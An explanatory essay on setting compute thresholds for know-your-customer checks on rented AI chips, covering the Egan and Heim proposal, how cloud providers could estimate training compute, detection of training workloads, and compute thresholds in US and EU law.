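# Setting the compute threshold for know-your-customer checks on rented AI computing

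## What the threshold is for

A know-your-customer threshold for AI computing is the amount of rented computing power above which a cloud company must find out who its customer is. Banks have long had to verify their clients' identities, and in the United States they must also report cash transactions above $10,000. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government extend this idea to companies that rent out AI chips. Their scheme would place most of its requirements on customers above the threshold, so the choice of threshold largely determines what the scheme can do.

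### Compute, cloud rental and export controls

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. During training, software uses a large body of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP and FLOP/s differ as miles differ from miles per hour. A slow cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a month. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as many operations, so 10^26 is ten thousand times 10^22.

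Most AI developers rent chips from compute providers, mainly cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These providers bill by the chip-hour and can estimate the number of operations from those hours.

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations and people who can receive specified goods only under a licence. The list includes businesses, research institutions and government bodies, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs*. BIS's regulations allow a listing when there is a reasonable belief that someone is involved in activities contrary to US national security or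 foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

### The gap and the proposal

In 2023 these controls applied to chips as physical goods. A Chinese laboratory that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent the same chip by the hour, and no US rule required the cloud company to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap. They also worried that frontier models, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities, might help someone in any country run a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. The government could not reliably tell who was training such models, but it could start by looking at customers who placed very large orders for compute.

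The scheme had two aims from the beginning, and a single threshold was meant to serve both. The proposal recommends that the Commerce Department define a threshold that "captures frontier AI models and risks of bolstering an adversarial military's capability". But it bases the level only on frontier models, arguing that they are most likely to appear at the largest scales of training and that the threshold should therefore sit at the largest scale of the day. It offers no similar argument about how much compute a military would need to do something worrying.

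Egan and Heim suggested starting at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no figure in operations. At that level the scheme would have covered only a handful of models, all from developers able to handle the paperwork. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. They expected more customers to exceed the threshold over time, since the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months, and they wanted government and industry to review the level regularly.

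Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) supported a higher threshold in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department. They backed 10^26 operations as a starting point, the same figure as the initial reporting threshold in the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. They put GPT-4 well below that figure, though their October threshold would have covered it. The December threshold appealed to them partly because it left out existing models and covered the next generation.

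A company that crossed the threshold would go through checks that Egan and Heim adapted from banking. The provider would confirm that the company exists by collecting proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors. It would then identify the people behind the company, including every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would also check the answers against government registries, get a general description of what the compute is for, and ask about anyone the customer sublets it to.

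Providers would have to report customers who match a profile that the government has marked as high-risk. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs: a place on the Entity List, a director affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. They also propose changing the export rules so that providers would need a licence to supply above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List.

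The checks are meant to begin before the customer reaches the threshold, with warnings as the customer approaches it. A customer who reaches it without completing the checks would lose access. The provider does not have to look at the customer's code or data, but without doing so it has to take the stated purpose largely on trust. Egan and Heim concede that this purpose is difficult to verify.

### Why checks and not a ban

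A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 took a simpler approach. It would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because they thought it would reduce American cloud companies' and chipmakers' market share and push China to build its own chips or rent elsewhere. They do not estimate the size of either effect.

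Their better argument is about control. Once a chip has left the country, the buyer can resell it or pool it with others, and the US government can neither see how the buyer uses it nor take it back. A rented chip supplies computing only while the rental lasts. Heim and Egan compare the two channels:

| What the government might want to control | Chips shipped abroad | Chips rented through the cloud |
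|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | At the first sale only | Yes, if providers check end users well enough |
| Who the user is | At the first sale only | Possible, through customer checks |
| What the user does | No | Partly: the volume of use indicates the scale of a project |
| Changing or ending access later | No | Yes, at any time |

On their account, the government could therefore wait. They wrote in December 2023 that no existing foundation model had proved dangerous enough to warrant strong restrictions. American companies would probably be the first to build and test the next generation, and if the tests revealed a serious military use, the government could quickly cut off a whole country. Until then, it would restrict organisations on the Entity List and monitor everyone else.

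The argument from reversibility holds for access to compute, but not for what the compute has produced. When a training run ends, the customer can download the model, and closing the account afterwards does not get it back. A check is therefore useful only if it happens before the run finishes, and preferably before it starts. The case for waiting has a similar weakness, because it depends on having ample time between the first American evidence of danger and a customer of concern completing a comparable model on rented chips. In November 2026 the US government decided against waiting and restricted remote access for Chinese companies, among others (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press).

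### What the proposal leaves out

Egan and Heim consider only the development of models and leave inference for later work. This omission matters particularly for the military aim, because an army that already has a good model, whether its own or a downloaded one, still needs compute to run it, and the threshold isn't designed to cover that compute. In practice, though, a provider that simply added up chip-hours would count both training and inference, because an hour of each looks the same on a bill.

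They also leave out small models that are dangerous. They mention some that have already raised concerns about biochemical weapons and others that could support more targeted cyberattacks, none of which took massive compute to build. In their view, a threshold low enough to include these models would burden the whole industry and produce too much information to be useful. They would leave these dangers to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on particular actors.

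That is a reasonable division of labour if the worry is general-purpose models. It fits less well with Heim and Egan's other aims. They list Chinese domestic surveillance among the abuses of American computing that they hope to prevent, and facial recognition is an obvious tool for it. In September 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the White House was considering a similar reporting rule. It quoted Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, who objected that facial recognition has done real harm with far less compute and called the plan "very shortsighted" for anyone whose concern is the harm that AI does.

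### Misses and over-capture

A threshold can go wrong by leaving a dangerous customer unchecked (a miss) or by checking a harmless one (over-capture). "Dangerous" here covers anyone whose work strengthens an adversary's military, and anyone training a frontier model, however responsible, because the government wants to know about every such model. Heim and Egan use the corresponding statistical terms when they discuss how a provider might recognise a large training run. They say a good indicator is sensitive, meaning that it detects every run of concern, and specific, meaning that it ignores everything else.

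When the threshold misses a customer, the provider has no verified identity for them and sends the government no report, and the Entity List's licence requirement has no effect. As a partial remedy, Heim and Egan propose that cloud companies report twice a year how much compute they sell to each region, both above and below the threshold. These figures would show a surge of small Chinese jobs, but not a single job run by one institute.

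An unnecessary check places little burden on any single customer, since a company that has opened a bank account has most of the documents to hand. The total expense grows with the number of customers checked. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They attribute the difference in cost between bank checks and their own scheme to scope, since banks check every customer but very few computing customers come near 10^26 operations.

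Some of the harm is harder to quantify. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Semafor pointed out that the White House plan would require it to report a start-up that was buying compute on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Others told Semafor that careless rules could amount to surveillance. Customers who dislike the checks may also move to providers in countries that have none. If enough of them do, checking too many customers will cause the system to miss some it should catch, because their usage will be recorded elsewhere.

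Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases over-capture, and raising it does the reverse. Egan and Heim expected this trade-off to be mild because they predicted that a great many customers would use tiny amounts of compute, a few would use enormous amounts, and almost none would fall in between. If that is right, any threshold between the two groups will work.

### Four customers

To test this, suppose that four customers each rent from one provider and spend their whole budget on a single training run. Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million at late 2023 cloud prices. The costs below are scaled from that estimate.

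The large developer spends about $700 million to train a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations. This is the customer people had in mind in 2023.

The efficient developer trains a frontier-quality model with 6×10^25 operations, for about $210 million. Anthropic now resembles this developer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a cutoff at 10^26 alone can therefore miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

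The retailer trains a system that recommends products to shoppers, using 10^25 operations at a cost of about $35 million. This kind of project is real, though the compute level here is hypothetical. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) calculates training compute for recommendation models with the formula researchers use for language models, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the small units of data a model reads). By that formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The paper also found that recommendation models improve predictably with scale, though its experiments were small. A retailer with enough data could have an ordinary business reason to train a very large one.

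An institute with links to an adversary's military downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to use. It then adapts the model to military work using 10^22 operations, at a cost of about $35,000.

A correct scheme would check both developers and the institute, and would leave the retailer alone. Here is what happens at four possible levels, with a check for any customer at or above the line:

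| Threshold (operations) | Large developer (2×10^26) | Efficient developer (6×10^25) | Retailer (10^25) | Institute (10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Checked | **Miss** | Left alone | **Miss** |
| 3×10^25 | Checked | Checked | Left alone | **Miss** |
| 10^25 | Checked | Checked | **Over-capture** | **Miss** |
| 10^22 | Checked | Checked | **Over-capture** | Checked |

Any other threshold also produces at least one error, because it would have to be 10^22 or lower to check the institute and higher than 10^25 to spare the retailer. The bottom row also looks better than it is, because the retailer represents everyone who spends more than about $35,000 on a harmless training run, and these customers far outnumber military institutes.

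Without the institute, any threshold above 10^25 and no higher than 6×10^25 sorts the other three correctly, so one number can serve the frontier aim. But that range leaves room for error of only a factor of six, much less than the empty gap Egan and Heim were counting on.

They would say that leaving the institute unchecked does no strategic harm, because they argue that a small amount of rented compute gives a Chinese user nothing it could not get at home. That is plausible for $35,000 worth of chip time. But this argument measures the danger by how much compute the customer gains from the rental. An institute that starts from an open-weight model also benefits from the much larger sum that somebody else spent on training it, which does not appear on the institute's bill.

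Egan and Heim raise the possibility of two tiers, with a light identity check on every cloud account and the full set of checks above the threshold. The light check might well identify the institute if it signed up under its own name. But the licence requirement they recommend for the Entity List applies only to compute above the threshold, so even a provider that recognised the institute as a listed organisation would have no duty under that rule to turn it away.

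## Counting compute from a cloud provider's records

The training compute was given for the two developers, the retailer and the institute. A real provider would have to estimate it from records that show the chips a customer rented and the hours of use, but normally nothing about the model. Choices about chip speed, number formats and what counts as "training" can change the estimate several times over.

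### From chip-hours to operations

The provider's calculation multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the customer's work achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time fetching numbers from memory and exchanging results with other chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how AI developers can tell whether the EU's AI Act applies to their models, give the same formula.

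Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many numbers because they are zero, but the lower, "dense" figure is the usual one for training. One H100 performs about 3.6×10^18 operations in an hour at full speed, and about 1.4×10^18 at 40 percent utilisation. At the lower rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, and 10^26 take about 70 million. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). A cluster of that size would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation.

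The provider can often do this sum before the customer starts. An order for 20,000 H100s for six months comes to about 88 million chip-hours, or 1.2×10^26 operations. Egan and Heim expect most large customers to place orders like this, because chips are scarce and anyone spending tens of millions of dollars will normally negotiate with a sales team. For customers who add compute as they go, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, those warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million H100 chip-hours.

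Utilisation is the input a provider knows least about. The provider counts the chips and hours itself, and Nvidia publishes the peak speed, but utilisation depends on how well the customer's software runs. Published examples use different values. For a model that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours, the European Commission assumes 50 percent and arrives at 6.5×10^23 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes 34 percent, which would put the same model at 4.5×10^23. It also estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 34 percent utilisation, that cluster would perform 1.6×10^26, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26.

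Monitoring tools often report utilisation in a different sense, as the share of time a chip is busy with anything. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* puts utilisation during training at close to 80 percent, which appears to be a figure of this kind, since the paper deals with power demand. A provider that put 80 percent into the formula instead of 40 would double the count.

A regulator could avoid the problem by telling providers to count every rented chip as if it ran at peak speed. Then 28 million H100 chip-hours would count as 10^26 operations, although a customer working at 40 percent utilisation would have performed only 4×10^25. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, accepts this method, at least for a first assessment. The European Commission instead multiplies by utilisation, so at 40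 percent the two methods give totals that differ by a factor of 2.5 from the same hardware records.

The provider could also measure what the chips do. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, based on the rented hardware and an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, based on readings such as instruction counters, memory traffic or power draw. *FLOP around and find out* (2026) tested the empirical approach by running 88 small imitation training jobs on two older Nvidia chips. It used two-thirds of the jobs to learn how much energy an operation takes, then estimated the operations in the remaining third. The best version had a median error of 10.4 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for power readings alone, so the more complicated readings reduced the error only slightly.

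That level of accuracy would satisfy the European Commission, which allows developers an error of 30 percent. But the experiment used only two chips, and its results may not hold for a cluster of 16,000. The median error also rose to about 25 percent when the experimenter designed jobs to mislead the estimator.

### The developer's count

A developer can calculate training compute without any hardware records. For most language models, the standard approximation is the formula that gave the retailer's total:

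operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The software first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those "active" parameters are counted.

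Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion operations, which is 9.6×10^25, or roughly 10^26.

The two formulas would give about the same answer if the provider knew the exact utilisation of this run and the customer rented chips for nothing else. In practice, the provider's figure is likely to be higher. Customers pay for chips even when they sit idle between jobs or after hardware failures. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which adds operations that the developer's formula leaves out. If the customer trained this model but paid for 90 million H100 chip-hours in total, the provider would count 1.3×10^26 operations at an assumed 40 percent utilisation, a third more than the developer would.

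The developer's count is closer to what a rule about models needs, but a cloud provider cannot calculate it unless the customer discloses the number of parameters and tokens. A customer with something to hide could understate both much more easily than it could falsify billing records.

### Number formats and chip speed

Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless wants developers to count every operation equally, arguing that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations. The European Commission has the same rule.

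For a provider, this means that one chip-hour can contain twice as many operations as another, and the bill does not show the difference. Combined with the choice between peak speed and actual utilisation, it gives four possible answers to the question of when an H100 customer reaches 10^26:

| What the provider assumes | H100 chip-hours to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 70 million |
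| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 35 million |
| 16-bit numbers, peak speed | 28 million |
| 8-bit numbers, peak speed | 14 million |

A rule that sets the threshold at "10^26 operations" without defining how to count them could mean any of these. Under the strictest reading, a provider would check a customer after a fifth of the chip-hours allowed under the most lenient one.

US export controls measure chip performance in total processing performance (TPP), which largely removes the problem of number formats. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. Where the formats give different results, the highest one applies.

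TPP measures speed, though, while a training threshold is a total number of operations. Chips' speeds add up, so 1,000 H100s have a TPP of about 15.8 million, and the US limit of 12 million TPP on computing rented by foreign customers corresponds to about 760 H100s. A provider can check a limit like this when a customer signs the contract. But the limit is the same whether a cluster is rented for an afternoon or a year, so a customer who stays below it can still perform many operations by running the chips for longer.

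Converting between a limit in TPP and a limit in operations requires a time period. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the speed in trillions of operations per second. Multiplying that speed by a trillion, by the utilisation and by the number of seconds gives the total operations. For example, a thousand H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilisation perform about 1.2×10^25 operations. The table below shows how long clusters of different sizes need, with 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation.

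| H100s | TPP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8 million | 293 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 1.58 billion | 3 days | 29 days |

The top row also shows why a limit on total operations must specify the period over which they are counted. If a provider never resets the count, a company that steadily rents 1,000 chips for ordinary work will cross 10^26 after eight years, so crossing the threshold will no longer indicate unusual use. With a monthly reset, a customer with 10,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 without crossing the threshold. A rolling year would cover most long training runs, though it would also count everything else the customer did that year. Heim and colleagues want providers to record both speed and total operations, partly because speed can expose a customer who divides a run between accounts.

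### What counts as training

The chips that train a finished model usually do a lot of other work first. Developers try out designs, abandon runs that go badly and repeat stages with different data. In a footnote, Egan and Heim estimate that a customer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the actual training. This matters a good deal for a threshold that relies on chip-hours.

Even the compute behind a finished model is harder to count than it once was. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad collection of data, made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Developers now use much more compute after pre-training and on work around it, and Epoch AI warns that the rules often leave this compute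 out.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. Much of the compute goes to producing the attempts, which runs on the chip as inference. Similarly, a developer may run one model for weeks to generate synthetic text for training another. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs and can become much more capable than its own training compute would suggest.

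The European Commission's general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but it intends to base its enforcement on them. The count includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, compute used for attempts in reinforcement learning should count too, although the guidelines do not mention these attempts by name.

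A developer need not count tests of the finished model, experiments that only informed its researchers, or the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the training of a parent model in distillation. A developer could therefore use 10^26 operations on a parent and 10^24 on a student, and report a figure for the student that includes the generation of any private training data but none of the parent's 10^26. This exclusion is practical, since otherwise every student's total would include its parent's, but it makes the reported figure a poor guide to what a distilled model can do.

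The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations, published a year earlier, are narrower. Like the Commission, the Forum leaves out discarded versions and calculations repeated to save memory. It would add up the compute of separately trained models if the developer combines them and trains the result further, but it would count a chatbot and a separate safety filter as two models. It gives no rule for synthetic data or distillation. The table compares both approaches with what a provider sees.

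| Work on rented chips | On the provider's bill | EU count | Industry count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that adjusts the final model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Yes | No | No |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Yes | No rule |
| Training reward models | Yes | No | No rule |
| Testing the finished model | Yes | No | No rule |
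| Answering users' questions | Yes | No | No |

Later changes to a model also need a rule. If the original developer continues to train it, the European Commission adds the new compute to the old total. If another company modifies it, that company takes on a developer's duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission reasons that a change of that size is likely to alter the model's capabilities or risks significantly. For an open-weight model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3×10^24. The military institute's 10^22 operations would be far below that, at one-thousandth of the original compute.

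Both sets of rules address developers, who know what each job was for. A cloud provider doesn't know this, so it can apply the exclusions only if the customer explains the work or the provider can infer its purpose from outside.

### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies in late 2023 and early 2024 and sorted the information available to providers into layers. Every provider has billing data, which shows the type and number of chips a customer rented and for how many hours. Providers also monitor power consumption and network traffic across a cluster to keep it running. Some collect more detailed readings from individual machines, such as how heavily each chip and its memory are used. Providers generally cannot see the customer's code, data or model, and many promise customers not to look.

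Some services use confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts the customer's work so that even the cloud company cannot read it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that virtualisation, which lets several customers share one machine, can also hide detailed readings and make it harder to tell whose work a chip is doing. Virtualisation should matter less for frontier training, since a customer who needs thousands of chips will usually rent whole machines.

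A provider can learn a good deal about large customers from billing data alone. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to involve tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. The chips would work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little data passed between the cluster and the internet. By contrast, the traffic of a service that answers users' questions comes from outside and rises and falls with demand. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the type of cluster and how its chips connect, since the customer must specify both in the order.

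Training and inference also differ in power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 percent of power capacity unused, because many chips reached peak power at the same time, while inference left about 21 percent.

### Telling training from inference

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these differences to build an automatic classifier. They took nine readings that Nvidia chips provide by default, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They collected about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, with at most eight chips at a time. The classifier correctly separated training from everything else in 98.2 percent of cases.

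This is impressive for such simple data, but the classifier's errors could still overwhelm a provider. It wrongly labelled about 3 percent of other work as training. If a provider applied it to 100 training jobs and 10,000 other jobs, it would correctly flag about 99 training jobs and wrongly flag about 300 others, so three out of four alerts would be false. A provider could reduce that share by looking only at customers with enough chips for a large run, which is also how Heim and colleagues recommend starting.

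Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models the classifier had not been trained on. The most recognisable part of training was the step that updates the model's parameters, which does not occur in inference and puts the chip into a brief, quieter phase. An outside probe is mainly useful when the data centre's operator is under suspicion, because an operator can falsify its own software's readings, whereas a cloud company's customers do not normally control that software.

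Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. Against the hardest disguises, the accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp detected three of their four disguises at least 99 percent of the time after training their classifier on other disguises. They detected the fourth in 48 to 88 percent of recordings, and in at least 98 percent after adding a rule to detect the parameter update. These are good results for a first attempt, but they come from one chip, and a determined customer could try disguises beyond these four.

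Results at full scale are scarcer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognise training from the power draw of an entire data centre, but it relies on simulated data because real measurements were not available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to separate as the two converge. A reinforcement learning job already mixes them, since it spends much of its time generating text, which is inference.

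Customers could supply some of the missing information. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies keep a ledger of every chip-hour. Each entry would record whether the chips were doing research and development, serving customers, working for the company's own staff or checking for misuse. The company would estimate idle time separately, convert different chips into a common unit such as H100 equivalents, publish the totals and have an outside auditor check them. The ledger is designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a customer could also use it to show a cloud provider how much of its use was training. The provider could check the total against its bill.

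Such a ledger would still need a definition of training. Dean and Larsen count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as inference, whereas the European Commission's general principle would count them towards the model's training compute. Dean and Larsen also concede that a company that wanted to cheat could defeat the basic version of the ledger, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

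### A customer's use and a model's training compute

For a know-your-customer check, the provider may not need to separate training from inference because, as Heim and colleagues observe, a customer's total use sets an upper limit on any single job. If the total stays below 10^26 operations, the customer cannot have trained a model with that many on that provider's chips alone. This holds only if the provider assumes a high enough chip speed when estimating the total. A customer who trains efficiently with 8-bit numbers could exceed 10^26 while a provider that assumes 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation records half as much.

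Counting all of a customer's compute, rather than only training, also removes most of the reason to disguise training as inference. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A customer who used them would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same training, and so would reach a threshold on total use after less training.

When a provider counts all of a customer's use, the threshold no longer measures what most people mean by a model's training compute. The efficient developer trains a model with 6×10^25 operations. If Egan and Heim's multiple of two to four is right, its total use is between 1.2×10^26 and 2.4×10^26, so a provider with a threshold of 10^26 would still check it. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations therefore does not show that a customer like Anthropic would fall below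 a threshold of 10^26 on rented computing. That depends on how much the company rents for everything else, including inference for its users.

The retailer's count rises too. Its model takes 10^25 operations to train, but its total use could be 4×10^25, which puts it above the 3×10^25 threshold it was previously under. A regulator could raise the threshold to compensate, but the ratio of total use to training compute varies between customers. If the retailer experiments a lot and the efficient developer very little, the gap between them shrinks from a factor of six to a factor of three. If the retailer also runs its recommendation system for millions of shoppers on the same account, the gap could disappear.

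The institute's bill, by contrast, understates the compute behind its model, because it leaves out the training of the open-weight model the institute adapts. The same happens when a customer distils a model that somebody else trained, or brings one from another cloud. More careful counting can't fix this, because the provider's records cover only the computing done on its own chips.

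## Choosing a level that catches frontier models

A threshold measured in operations can catch frontier models only to the extent that models trained with more compute are more capable. For several years this looked like a safe assumption, and lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento relied on it, although the levels they chose differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure weakened the assumption.

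### Why compute stands in for capability

The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a language model's error to its size and the amount of data it learned from. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that error falls smoothly as training compute grows. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

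loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and data, both of which increase the number of operations training takes.

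If a developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and data, the formula gives a loss about 0.22 above the floor at 10^24 operations, 0.16 at 10^25 and 0.11 at 10^26. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks this gap by about 30 percent. These values are extrapolations, because Hoffmann and colleagues experimented with much smaller runs.

The curve of loss against compute has no step at 10^25, 10^26 or anywhere else, so a regulator has to justify the choice of level in some other way. Loss is also only loosely related to the abilities that worry governments. A small improvement in loss may bring a sudden new skill or none, so nobody can use the formula to predict when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack.

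Compute also has practical advantages. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that nobody can train a model without it, that it is objective, and that a regulator can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. Because cutting-edge runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares small companies and university groups. For a customer check, being able to estimate compute in advance matters most, because when a customer orders 20,000 chips, there is no model to test yet and the provider knows little except the size of the order.

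### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter, and hardly anyone argues that it measures danger directly. Regulators would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide what the developer must do based on other evidence, such as tests of the model. The paper also calls for regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics. Pistillo and colleagues take the same position, but Heim is an author of both papers and of the know-your-customer proposal, so the agreement is not fully independent. Outside this group, Microsoft suggested in 2023 that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", and OpenAI proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute.

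Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main objection was that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing, so a fixed threshold soon corresponds to a different level of performance than it did when a government chose it. Newer small models regularly outperform older large ones. Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates released in September 2023, took about 3.8×10^24 operations to train, by the standard formula. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released seven months later, took about a fifth as many operations and scored higher on common tests of coding and mathematics.

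Hooker added that developers improve models in ways that barely affect total training compute, such as choosing better data or letting a model reason for longer before it answers. She criticized governments for offering no evidence for the numbers they chose. If governments insisted on thresholds, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds based on the models released each year and to combine compute with other indicators of risk.

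A compute threshold may still catch frontier models despite examples like Falcon. Llama 3 8B overtook a large model from the previous year, but not the best large models of its own year. If better methods spread to everyone, the developers with the most compute should still have the best models, and regulators can find them by adjusting the threshold. This argument depends on methods spreading quickly. If one developer keeps a large advantage in efficiency, it can reach the frontier with much less compute than its rivals.

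Defenders of compute as a first filter tend to overlook that later scrutiny cannot catch a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because nobody will examine it. If the threshold captures a harmless model, later tests will show that it is harmless. Defenders should therefore prefer a low threshold with simple checks just above it, but most American lawmakers chose a high one.

### The levels in law

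President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold of this kind. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s.

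The order gave no reasons for these numbers. Its main threshold was higher than the compute used to train any model known at the time. The threshold for models trained on biological data was a thousand times lower, equivalent to a training run costing about $350,000 at the late 2023 prices used for the four example customers. A cloud provider would struggle to apply this lower threshold, because a bill looks the same whether the customer is training on proteins or on English text. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

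The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission explained that this level covered the most capable models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The US level, by contrast, was just above the best existing models. Under the Act, a developer can still argue that a model above the level is not that capable, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on grounds such as test results or number of users.

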